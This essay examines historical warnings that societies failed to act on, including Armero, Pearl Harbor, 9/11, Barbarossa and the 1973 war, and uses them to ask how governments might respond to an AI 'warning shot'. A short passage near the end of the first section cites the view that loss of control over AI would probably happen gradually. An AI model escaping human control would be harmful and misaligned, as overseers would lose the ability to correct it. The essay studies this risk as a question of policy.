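# Clear warnings that societies failed to act on, and what they imply for AI

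## What a clear warning is, and when a society has failed to act on it

Governments, armies and firms have repeatedly received credible warnings of a disaster in time to act, and have done little about them. The best-known cases include surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor, the nuclear accident at Fukushima, Hurricane Katrina, COVID-19, the financial crisis of 2008 and climate change. The warning-response gap is the failure to act adequately on a warning that somebody received. Intelligence officers, volcanologists and weather forecasters have each written about it at length. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now study the same cases to judge whether governments would respond to an early accident with an AI system.

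The Colombian town of Armero is an example of a society failing to act on a clear warning. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, began throwing out ash on 11 September 1985. Geologists mapped where the mud would run if an eruption melted the ice. They gave the map to officials on 7 October and urged them to start preparing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Contend Disaster Warning Often Is Ignored*, and a newspaper printed it a couple of days later. Flórez and Garzón recount that Colombian geologists had also sent the country's congress a report warning of an eruption within months or years. An 1845 mudflow over the same ground had killed 1,000 people, according to the National Academies. The volcano erupted on 13 November. The mud took about two hours to reach Armero, according to the US Geological Survey, which was enough time for people to get to higher ground, but most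 of them were in bed. The US National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991) puts the town's death toll at between 20,000 and 24,000.

### Warnings, forecasts and noise

A warning is a message that a specified harm may come unless something is done, and it must reach someone able to act. A forecast, such as "rain tomorrow, 30 per cent", is a forecast no matter who reads it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy as saying that forecasts have no value in themselves and gain it only by influencing their users' decisions.

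Writers on intelligence disagree about how much influence a warning needs. Grabo, who had spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, held in the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* that a warning is useless unless the official recognises it as one and trusts its source enough to act. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, counts a warning as a success once it has prompted a distinct decision, because intelligence officers are supposed to stay out of policy. Proctor's less demanding standard is better for judging the past, because doing nothing is sometimes the right decision.

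Because the definition includes an "unless", a warning can look mistaken afterwards if people heed it and prevent the harm. Grabo remarks that a non-event attracts no attention, which is one reason the familiar cases are nearly all failures.

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of harm is likely, without details of its time, place or form. Tactical warning is notice of a particular event, with enough of those details to act against it. The Armero map falls between the two, because it showed the place and form correctly but not the time. Practitioners disagree on where to draw the line. Grabo draws it by the time left, so that a warning is tactical once the attack is under way or the attacker can no longer call back his forces. Proctor reproduces three grades from a 2017 US military handbook, in which strategic warning comes months to years ahead, "operational" warning days to weeks, and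 tactical warning hours or less. He would rather drop the terms, partly because an office responsible for dangers six months to two years away can disown any danger outside that range. His complaint about bureaucracies is fair, but the distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of warning justify different responses and because, as Grabo observes, people who have had no strategic warning tend to ignore or misread tactical warning.

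Two more terms come from the study of surprise attacks. Signal is the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Proctor credits Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, with the idea of filtering signal from noise, and follows the scholar Michael Handel in tracing noise to the enemy, the general confusion of international affairs, and the analyst's own assumptions. Handel also argued that when an enemy may be planting false reports, a problem volcanologists don't have, analysts must treat true and false reports alike, so they have only noise before the event.

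### The six steps of a warning

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes four steps from evidence to action, taken from Thomas Mahnken. First, intelligence services collect evidence of an enemy's action or miss it. Second, analysts interpret the evidence or misinterpret it. Third, decision-makers who have the interpretation choose whether to act. Fourth, those who decide to act may do the right thing, the wrong thing or nothing. The third step combines whether the message arrived, whether its recipient believed it and what the recipient then decided. People fail at each of these for different reasons, so it is better to split them and count six steps.

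1. Observe. Someone has to notice the evidence. Grabo's humblest example of a break is the foreign newspaper that nobody has yet translated when the crisis comes.
2. Assess. Someone has to work out what the evidence means. Where protests have grown for years without bringing down a government, analysts come to treat this week's protest as more of the same. Proctor calls this the creep of normalcy, and notes that Robert Jervis found it in the CIA's work before the Shah of Iran fell in 1979.
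3. Communicate. The assessment has to reach a person with authority, in a form that the person recognises as a warning. Proctor complains that analysts often put warnings into slides and routine reports and hope that the reader will notice.
4. Believe. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead that Russia would attack Ukraine in 2022. The invasion still surprised Germany and France, Copple writes, because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.
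5. Decide. The recipient may believe the warning and hold back anyway. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, places the Colombian government here. The September eruption had ended a long period of official scepticism, but the government would not bear the economic or political cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm.
6. Carry out. People have to execute the decision. Armero had an emergency plan, and its critical review was due two days after the mud came.

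A chain like this can easily fail even when everyone in it is competent. If each step independently succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). In practice the steps affect one another. Grabo argues that failures to observe often begin as failures to assess, since nobody sends reconnaissance aircraft to look for a threat that analysts have already dismissed. The chain may also have to run more than once. At Armero, scientists had to warn officials, who then had to warn the town. The National Research Council found that the city's officials never recognised the risk, and that the official warning system failed to alert residents on the night of the disaster.

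### Four tests of clearness

Copple describes a planning session at which a group of US officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for future readers of their plan. Every officer contested the others' definitions, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they began. Copple argues against using the phrase. She says that American war plans rely on it and that planners take it to mean certainty, when even a high-confidence assessment is a statement of probability about what other people will do. She wants plans that call for action on ambiguous warning.

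Her conclusion goes further than her evidence. She examines two famous surprises, and she does not count the failures behind her claim that there have been dozens for every Ukraine. But her point about certainty does not depend on a count, because an adversary can change his mind the night before an attack and a volcano can go quiet for a year.

So a useful standard of clearness has to ask for less than certainty. Four tests will do:

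- The warning specified the harm: what would happen, to whom and roughly where.
- The source was credible, on what the recipient could know at the time.
- Someone with the authority to act received it.
- A feasible response existed, and there was time for it.

No test requires a date or a high probability. The Armero warning passes on harm because of the map, and on response because of the two hours and the higher ground. It passes on credibility at least from September. On authority, it passes for the national government but is doubtful for the town. By contrast, the warning of the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia fails the last test, at least as a warning to the Czechoslovak army. Grabo says there was an exceptional amount of information about Soviet aims and preparations, but that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome. It would therefore be unfair to list the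 case as one of negligence.

All four tests concern what people knew beforehand. They are harder to apply than they look because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning its outcome.

### When acting pays

A warning can pass every test and still not be worth acting on. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to judge the value of forecasts, gives the condition. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss that action would avoid and C the cost of acting. Acting pays when

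p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Palmer and Richardson explain that if precautions cost a tenth of the loss they would avoid, a user should take them whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10 per cent. The loss need not be financial, and in a disaster it includes human suffering. The rule works only if someone is willing to put a number on the loss.

The rule treats strategic and tactical warnings differently. Suppose a town lies below a volcano. Scientists first give a strategic warning that the chance of a deadly mudflow over the coming year is 10 per cent. Later, on the night of an eruption, they give a tactical warning that the chance is 30 per cent. All figures in this example are invented, and sums of money are in millions of dollars.

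| Response | Chance of mudflow | Loss avoided if it comes | Expected saving | Cost | Does acting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the town for a year | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | No |
| Install sirens and hold drills | 10% | 800 | 80 | 5 | Yes |
| Empty the town for one night | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 2 | Yes |

If the year-long evacuation had been the only possible response, the town would have been right to ignore the warning, even if the mudflow had come in the fifth month. Whether a decision is reasonable depends on the odds at the time. But strategic warning usually does justify spending on measures like the sirens, which are cheap, durable, and useful whenever the event comes.

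Voight calls the Armero catastrophe a calculated risk. The rule may excuse the government for not evacuating the town in October, when nobody could say how long people would have to stay away. The lack of any working way to get them out in two hours is much harder to excuse.

A warning can justify action even at a low probability if the possible loss is large. Grabo thought the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if an attack on Pearl Harbor had been judged even 10 per cent likely in early December 1941. But she did not think analysts should always report the worst case, since an intelligence service that did so would soon lose all credibility.

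That worry is about false alarms, one of four possible outcomes when a forecaster either warns or stays silent and the event either comes or does not. In the simplest version people act on every warning and the action averts the whole loss:

| | Event comes | Event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| No warning | Miss: costs L | Correct silence: costs nothing |

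CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the average expense over N forecasts as (hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / N, where C is the cost of responding to an alarm and L is the loss from a missed event. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, price Aesop's fable in this way. Each alarm costs $60, for an hour of six villagers' time at $10 each, and each missed wolf costs $600, for three lost sheep at $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as 90 per cent of his alarms might then be false. Suppose the wolf comes on four nights. A nervous boy who cries 20 times and catches all four visits costs the village $1,200, while a careful boy who cries once, correctly, and misses the other three visits costs it $1,860. The village should prefer the nervous boy, even though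 four in five of his alarms are false.

Roulston and Smith build the behaviour of the villagers in the fable into the model. They assume that the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues it, so people who hear many weak warnings mostly ignore them. If acting costs little and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises from near zero to 1/√3, or about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. The exact figure depends on an assumption chosen for its simplicity, and Roulston and Smith admit that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. Still, the model shows that a forecaster may have a good reason to hold back a warning that a perfectly rational public would want.

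Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of an event that would not have happened even if nobody had responded. Without that condition, every disaster that people prevented would count against the person who warned of it.

The table of outcomes has no category for Armero, because it records an unused warning as a hit for the forecaster even though the town suffers the full loss. A society can end up in this position in three ways. It may make no response, as when the map was published and there were, in the words of Robert Tilling of the USGS, "no evacuations ordered as a result of the map". It may do too little, which more fairly describes Colombia as a whole, where many people worked hard on preparations that were still unfinished in November. Or it may make the wrong response, as in Grabo's example of a mobilisation that is meant to deter an attack but provokes one. A society has therefore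 failed to act on a clear warning when the warning passed the four tests, the cost-loss rule favoured some available response given what people knew at the time, and the response was absent, too small or wrong.

### Why people concerned with AI study these cases

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI hope that a smaller event will come first and move governments to act. An AI warning shot is an event short of catastrophe, or a demonstration, that makes a larger danger from AI evident to the public or to governments. *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, instead limits the term to a global catastrophe that increases concern about worse ones, and uses "warning sign" for any event that increases concern. There may also be no single dramatic event. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of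 control over AI as something that would probably happen gradually.

No AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of Armero, so the record of other disasters is the closest evidence on what governments would do after a warning shot. The essayist Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, doubts that people would even recognize such an accident as a warning shot. He argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that one person may be alarmed by what another sees as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. In terms of the six steps, an accident only gives people something to observe. Somebody still has to assess what larger harm it points to and convince a government of that assessment.

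## Signals hidden among other reports: Pearl Harbor and 11 September

At Armero nobody doubted which volcano was dangerous, but people expecting a surprise attack may have plenty of evidence and still not know where to look. The standard account of this problem is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It examines the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 on the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy before. According to *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996), a US military study that summarises her book, she thought the Americans lacked only the date, a list of targets and a correct idea of how desperate and daring the Japanese were.

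Roberta Wohlstetter argues that the signals were missed because they lay among a mass of other reports, and because people notice the evidence that fits what they already expect. According to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier alerts had come to nothing. After an attack, the other reports fade from memory and the signals stand out. In a later essay, quoted in SKMurphy (2018), Wohlstetter compares looking back on Pearl Harbor to reading the last page of a detective story first and then finding the clues easy to spot.

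She claims that the signals were there and that people could tell them from noise only afterwards. The main items of evidence support these two claims to different degrees.

### What Washington and Hawaii knew in 1941

American codebreakers could read "Purple", the cipher Japan used for its most important diplomatic messages. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, from a Navy inquiry, recounts that the translations went every day to Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, and to the President and the State Department. On 5 November 1941 these officials learned that Tokyo had ordered its ambassador to complete an agreement with the United States by the 25th. On 22 November Tokyo moved the deadline to the 29th and told its ambassadors that after that "things are automatically going to happen". Officials in Washington correctly took this to mean that war was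 close, but Tokyo had not mentioned where it would attack.

Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, did not receive the translations. Stark sent him conclusions instead. On 24 November Stark warned him that Japan might make a surprise move "in any direction", including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. In a private letter of 17 October, Stark had told Kimmel that he did not believe the Japanese would "sail into us", and that he had toned down the official warning of the day before.

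Washington also held a message that concerned Pearl Harbor directly. In late September Tokyo had divided the harbour into five areas and asked its consul in Honolulu to report which ships lay in each. The Americans intercepted the request but did not translate it until October, and then thought it unimportant. They had some excuse, since Japan was also collecting information about ships and aircraft at Manila and Seattle. But nobody told Kimmel about it, or Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose Army troops were responsible for defending the fleet. Dorn (1995), who reviewed the two commanders' treatment for the US Defense Department in *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, thought that this message and others like it might have led them to see Hawaii as a likely target.

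The best-known warning did reach both men. On 27 November Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* prints it in full. Stark expected Japan to make an aggressive move within a few days, and thought it was preparing to land troops in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. He told Kimmel to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". The Army sent Short a similar warning.

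The dispatch of 27 November was more specific than the one of 24 November, which made it a worse warning for Hawaii. Stark's earlier dispatch had warned of a surprise move in any direction, but the new one listed places thousands of miles west of Hawaii. He later told investigators that he had named the targets he thought most likely and had not generally expected a raid on Hawaii. Admiral Turner, who drafted the dispatch, testified that he had expected some kind of attack there but had listed only the places where Japan might land troops. He testified after the attack, so hindsight may have influenced his memory.

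Kimmel and Short discussed the warning and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. Kimmel reinforced the outlying islands of Midway and Wake and kept most of his ships in port, while Short prepared against sabotage. In Washington, Turner had expected them to send out scouts and be ready for any form of attack, but nobody checked that they had. Short had orders to carry out reconnaissance, but his reply to the War Department described only his plans against sabotage, and Dorn found no sign that anyone there noticed the omission. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols and apparently did not ask. On 2 December Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, but he did not tell Short.

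The last signals came on the morning of the attack. Soon after seven o'clock, two privates at the Opana radar station detected a large flight of aircraft approaching from the north and telephoned the information centre. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was on his second day of training there, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. He told the Roberts Commission (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*) that he had heard a radio station broadcasting on his way to work in the small hours and took this as a sign that American bombers were flying in from the mainland. When the call came at about 7.20, he told the operator not to worry, and about half an hour later he heard the attack.

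A destroyer captain had also reported an enemy submarine before the air attack. His superior, Admiral Bloch, wondered whether it was the start of something. But there had been many such reports recently, and he dismissed the thought, according to an account printed by the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack.

The submarine and the radar contact fit Wohlstetter's argument best, because they looked like ordinary events to Bloch and Tyler. By then it was also too late for much of a response, since Short's fighters were on four hours' notice and the ammunition for his anti-aircraft guns was stored some distance from the batteries. The request for ship positions and the missing carriers fit her argument less well, because the people who had this evidence worked in a different office from the people who could have used it. Wohlstetter knew that noise was only one of the obstacles. Stanford University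 Press' *Pearl Harbor*, the publisher's summary of her book, also lists bureaucratic delay and secrecy.

### Unread codes and a false belief

Her claim that the signals were present needs a larger qualification. Parker's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* describes thousands of Japanese naval messages that American stations intercepted in 1941 but nobody could read at the time. The Japanese navy's main code, JN-25, used a book of about 30,000 number groups, which clerks disguised by adding random numbers. The US Navy had few codebreakers and linguists, and assigned most of them to diplomatic messages. When analysts later read the naval messages, they found details of the attacking force's existence, objective and even location.

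Parker thinks it "possible, even probable" that reading the messages in time would have significantly altered the early course of the war. That is a guess, but the messages do show that part of the failure came at the first two of the six steps. The Americans collected the best evidence but did not learn what it meant in time, so noise had little to do with this part of the failure.

Noise also doesn't easily explain why American forces in the Philippines reacted slowly after Pearl Harbor. News of that attack reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft attacked there, so the commanders could hardly have missed the signal. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* gives one reason for the slow reaction. American intelligence knew that Japan's six large carriers were busy at Hawaii, and wrongly believed that Japan's Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa, now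 Taiwan.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book. He called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder". He thought the government was unusually alert, but so busy thinking through Japan's obvious moves that it failed to hedge against the one Japan made. Planners, he wrote, tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He also listed everyday ways in which a government gets surprised: officials assume somebody else is dealing with the problem, consider intelligence too secret to give to the people who need it, or disconnect an alarm because it has gone off too often.

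The evidence on Pearl Harbor supports Schelling. An attack by carrier aircraft was unfamiliar, but American officers had reason to think it possible. Dorn points out that the US Navy's own exercises in the 1930s and a British raid on the Italian fleet at Taranto in 1940 had shown that it could be done. Parker found that the commander of the US Asiatic Fleet had told Washington in 1934 that any Japanese attack would come without a declaration of war. By 1941 he had died, and his report had been forgotten in the files.

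### The summer of 2001

If the failure at Pearl Harbor was ordinary, we would expect similar failures even in a government with much larger intelligence services. After the war, the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor recommended centralising American intelligence, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. On 11 September 2001, nearly 3,000 people died when members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist group led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon.

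The 9/11 Commission's chapter on the warnings, *The System Was Blinking Red*, takes its title from a remark by CIA director George Tenet about the summer of 2001. Between 20 January and 10 September, more than 40 of the short intelligence articles in the President's Daily Brief related to bin Laden. In late June, the intelligence agencies told officials to expect "spectacular" attacks with many casualties. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote on 28 June that a major attack was likely in July.

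Most of the reports concerned possible attacks abroad, in many different places. On 24 May alone officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy, and with a cell in Canada that an anonymous caller thought might attack the United States. Other reports concerned Israel, Saudi Arabia and a summit in Genoa. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was merely testing American reactions. In late July the reports of an imminent attack stopped, and other intelligence suggested that al-Qaeda had postponed its plans by up to two months.

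The government did a good deal about the threats abroad. It closed its embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to break up suspected cells. It did very little at home. On 5 July the CIA briefed officials from the immigration, aviation and other domestic agencies, who left believing they could not pass the warning on to their field staff. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

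President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with an article in the Daily Brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. Much of the article concerned events between 1997 and 1999. But the CIA also reported recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York and suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", and said the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations.

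Two of the CIA analysts who worked on the article saw it as a chance to explain that the danger was current and serious. Bush told the Commission that he had read it as historical and that the 70 investigations had heartened him. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests the analysts did not make their warning plain enough. They gave no target or date and asked for no decision. The Commission found no sign that the President and his top advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack inside the United States again before 11 September.

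The reports from the summer of 2001 were good evidence that al-Qaeda meant to attack somewhere. But the Commission said it could not be certain whether they related to the 11 September plot at all, so some of them may not have been warnings of the hijackings.

### Information that one office held and another needed

The more specific clues were lower down, in the files of the CIA and the FBI. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, warned his headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. No manager at headquarters saw his memo before the attacks. The agent was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the Commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot,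 though doing so might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

In August a French citizen, Zacarias Moussaoui, started lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota, although he knew little about flying. FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected that he was planning to hijack a plane, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop under a kind of warrant that required evidence that he was working for a foreign power or a terrorist organisation. FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak and did not apply for the warrant. A supervisor in Minneapolis protested that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and a headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen.

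The missing evidence existed, but it emerged only after the attacks. On 13 September the British government received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and passed it on the same day. Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999 and was cooperating with investigators, also recognised him from the camps. The Commission judged that either piece of evidence would have broken the deadlock. Tenet heard about the case on 23 August, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al-Qaeda, regarded the case as the FBI's business and did not raise it with the White House.

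The warnings about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers, were the least obscured by other reports. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000, and knew that he had an American visa. In March 2000 it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist. On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs from Malaysia to FBI agents in New York. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's journey but said nothing. He later explained that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he landed in New York.

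On 21 August, an FBI analyst working at the CIA, whom the Commission calls "Mary", found the cable about Hazmi's flight. According to the Commission, she understood its importance at once. Both names went on the watchlist three days later, but the men were already in the country. The FBI labelled the search "routine", which allowed 30 days to complete it, and gave it to one agent who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead. Headquarters kept more experienced agents out of the search because of a rule separating intelligence from criminal investigations. The Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rule.

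Mary's reaction is strong evidence against Wohlstetter's second claim, at least in this case. She could pick out the signal three weeks before the attack because she had the relevant cables and somebody had asked her to read them. She did not foresee the hijackings, but she knew enough to want Mihdhar found. The Commission thought the FBI might have derailed the plot by detaining the two men, although investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time.

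Noise better explains why senior officials looked abroad. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the attacks "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Agencies such as the CIA watched for attacks on Americans overseas, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. The domestic agencies had no plan for such a threat, and nobody told them to make one.

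In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart traces failures like these to the agencies' structure, culture and career incentives. She argues that these kept the CIA and the FBI from adapting to terrorism after the Cold War, and that individual carelessness explains little. The Commission's evidence fits her argument well. A CIA officer told the Commission that his agency played a "zone defense", with each desk watching a region, while the FBI followed individual suspects. When the CIA lost track of Mihdhar in Asia, the desk officer moved on to other work. Several people at the CIA later opened the cable about Los Angeles, but none of them was responsible for following it up.

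Her explanation also accounts for why the response was vigorous abroad but feeble at home. The agencies that worked overseas had practised routines for a terrorist threat, and the domestic ones did not. It is less good at explaining success. American agencies were hardly better organised in December 1999, when border officers caught Ressam, so division alone cannot explain why agencies fail. James Wirtz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes in an article for Centrum Balticum that scholars get criticised for studying intelligence failures and ignoring successes.

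### Whether officials lacked a warning or a decision

Some former intelligence officers think the main problem was failing to act on warnings rather than failing to detect threats. One, writing in The Cipher Brief, lists the brief of 6 August among correct warnings that never led to decisions. He argues that officials have a personal reason to wait, because they are visibly responsible if they act on a warning and nothing happens, but share the blame with many others if they ignore one that proves true. He adds that nobody in government has the specific job of turning warnings into action. Richard Betts, a scholar of surprise attacks, likewise blames leaders' disbelief more than missing evidence.

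The strategic warning was plain. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* recounts that in July 1995 the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and said the danger would grow over the next several years. They named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. In January 2001 Clarke warned Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that al-Qaeda had a presence in the country.

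In both 1941 and 2001, officials believed that an attack was coming and took real precautions where they expected it, so "they did not decide" is too simple a description of either year. By the four tests of clearness, the war warning of 27 November was not a clear warning to Hawaii, because Stark did not say that the harm might come there. The brief of 6 August was a little clearer, since the CIA at least named the United States. Neither was a clear warning of the attack that followed, so it's unfair to blame Kimmel or Bush, on that evidence alone, for not preventing it.

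The officials are easier to criticise for their lack of general readiness, because they could have prepared without knowing the date or the target. Wohlstetter would probably have agreed. She ended her book by saying that governments have to accept uncertainty and that "our plans must work without" certainty, and later wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision".

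In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration could order new security measures at any time. It warned airlines about hijacking, but none of its directives that summer tightened security at checkpoints or on board aircraft. Tighter checks might not have stopped the hijackers, but by the cost-loss rule they were probably worth having after the 1995 warning, regardless of when or where an attack might come. Dorn reaches a similar judgement about Hawaii. Kimmel did not have enough aircraft to search in every direction, but he could have posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. Dorn thought a higher state of alert might not have prevented the attack, which killed 2,403 Americans, but could have made the disaster smaller.

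## Warnings received and disbelieved: Barbarossa, Yom Kippur and 7 October

Kimmel and Short could fairly say that nobody had told them Hawaii was the target, but other victims of surprise attack have had less excuse. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) examines wars from Germany's conquest of western Europe in 1940 to the Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concludes that intelligence services usually give warning, and that surprise succeeds because political leaders don't believe them.

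In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argues that analysis and decision are not separate stages, since leaders' expectations affect both what analysts report and how leaders read it. Leaders also delay. According to *Surprise Attack and Strategic Warning*, a set of seminar notes summarising his work, they demand more accuracy on the most important questions, which are the hardest to answer accurately. In terms of the six steps, Betts expects failures at belief or decision more often than at observation.

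### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, in Operation Barbarossa. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, reports that by one count Joseph Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings of the invasion. Some were very accurate. *Stalin's Blindness*, in the Washington Examiner, recounts that on 26 March, 88 days before the invasion, the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported that the Romanian general staff had "precise information" of a German attack in two or three months.

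The figure of 87 probably overstates how clear the picture was. Steury points out that German troop movements in July 1940, for example, were not necessarily connected to an invasion. Stalin also had reason to distrust Winston Churchill, who tried to warn him while Britain was fighting Germany and badly needed allies. But Steury agrees with Murphy that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was to blame for ignoring it.

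Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack until he had settled his war with Britain. He also came to believe that Germany would make demands before it attacked. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, describes how German disinformation led Soviet agents to report both that war was coming and that Hitler was planning blackmail. The ultimatum theory could explain almost any evidence. A country that wants to extort concessions also masses troops on the border, so more German divisions made the expected blackmail look more serious.

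Many British officials believed in the ultimatum too. According to the same blog, some still believed in it after reading decrypted German war orders. They had no reason to fear Hitler's reaction if they prepared for war, and they didn't risk being shot for being wrong. So the theory was probably a mistake that a sensible person could make, not just a product of Stalin's peculiar mind.

Stalin went to unusual lengths to avoid provoking Germany. He let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory and let German soldiers cross the border to gather intelligence. He had some reason for caution, because his purges had gutted the army's leadership and he wanted time to rebuild it. But he also kept large forces close to the frontier. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whom Steury cites, interprets this as a demonstration of strength. When the Germans attacked, they encircled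 hundreds of thousands of these troops and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Fear of provocation can justify forgoing some defensive preparations, but Stalin could have dispersed and hidden his aircraft without threatening anyone.

Stalin's subordinates learned what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, insisted on giving him bad news. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, according to HistoryNet, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Their treatment is good evidence for Betts's claim that analysis and decision affect each other. Stalin's disbelief made his subordinates less likely to pass on later warnings accurately, so he was partly responsible for the poor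 quality of what he read.

### The Israeli conception of 1973

Israeli intelligence officers made a similar mistake, although they did not face execution for bringing bad news. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and offset the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This theory became known as "the conception".

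The conception was a fair account of earlier Egyptian thinking. Egypt had lost its air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, and its leaders did not want to repeat that. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a more limited war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles, so he no longer needed the bombers.

Israeli analysts kept explaining the warning signs in ways that fit the conception. They took the Egyptian build-up along the canal for an annual exercise. They thought Syria was massing troops for fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. They had no good explanation for why Soviet advisers' families suddenly left just before the war, but they still rated war unlikely. *Analysis, War, and Decision* attributes the failure largely to officials who disregarded signs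 of war because these contradicted finished intelligence assessments.

Explaining away warning signs one at a time is dangerous. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1 per cent chance of war and sees four signs, each three times as likely before a war as before an exercise. If the signs are independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 81:99, and the chance of war is 45 per cent. An analyst who finds an innocent explanation for each sign, and then forgets about it, still puts the chance at 1 per cent. In practice the signs are not independent, because a large exercise could produce several of them together, so the right answer lies somewhere between 1 and 45 per cent. But an analyst who stays just as confident in a theory, however many exceptions it needs, is not testing it.

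The conception had also seemed to pass a test in May 1973, when there were signs of an Egyptian attack and military intelligence judged war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was more worried and ordered an expensive partial mobilisation, but no war followed. Betts notes that Israel's commanders thought war more likely in May than in October. Elazar had lost credibility, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts's source is a personal communication with Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, so this is an expert's report, not a document from the time.

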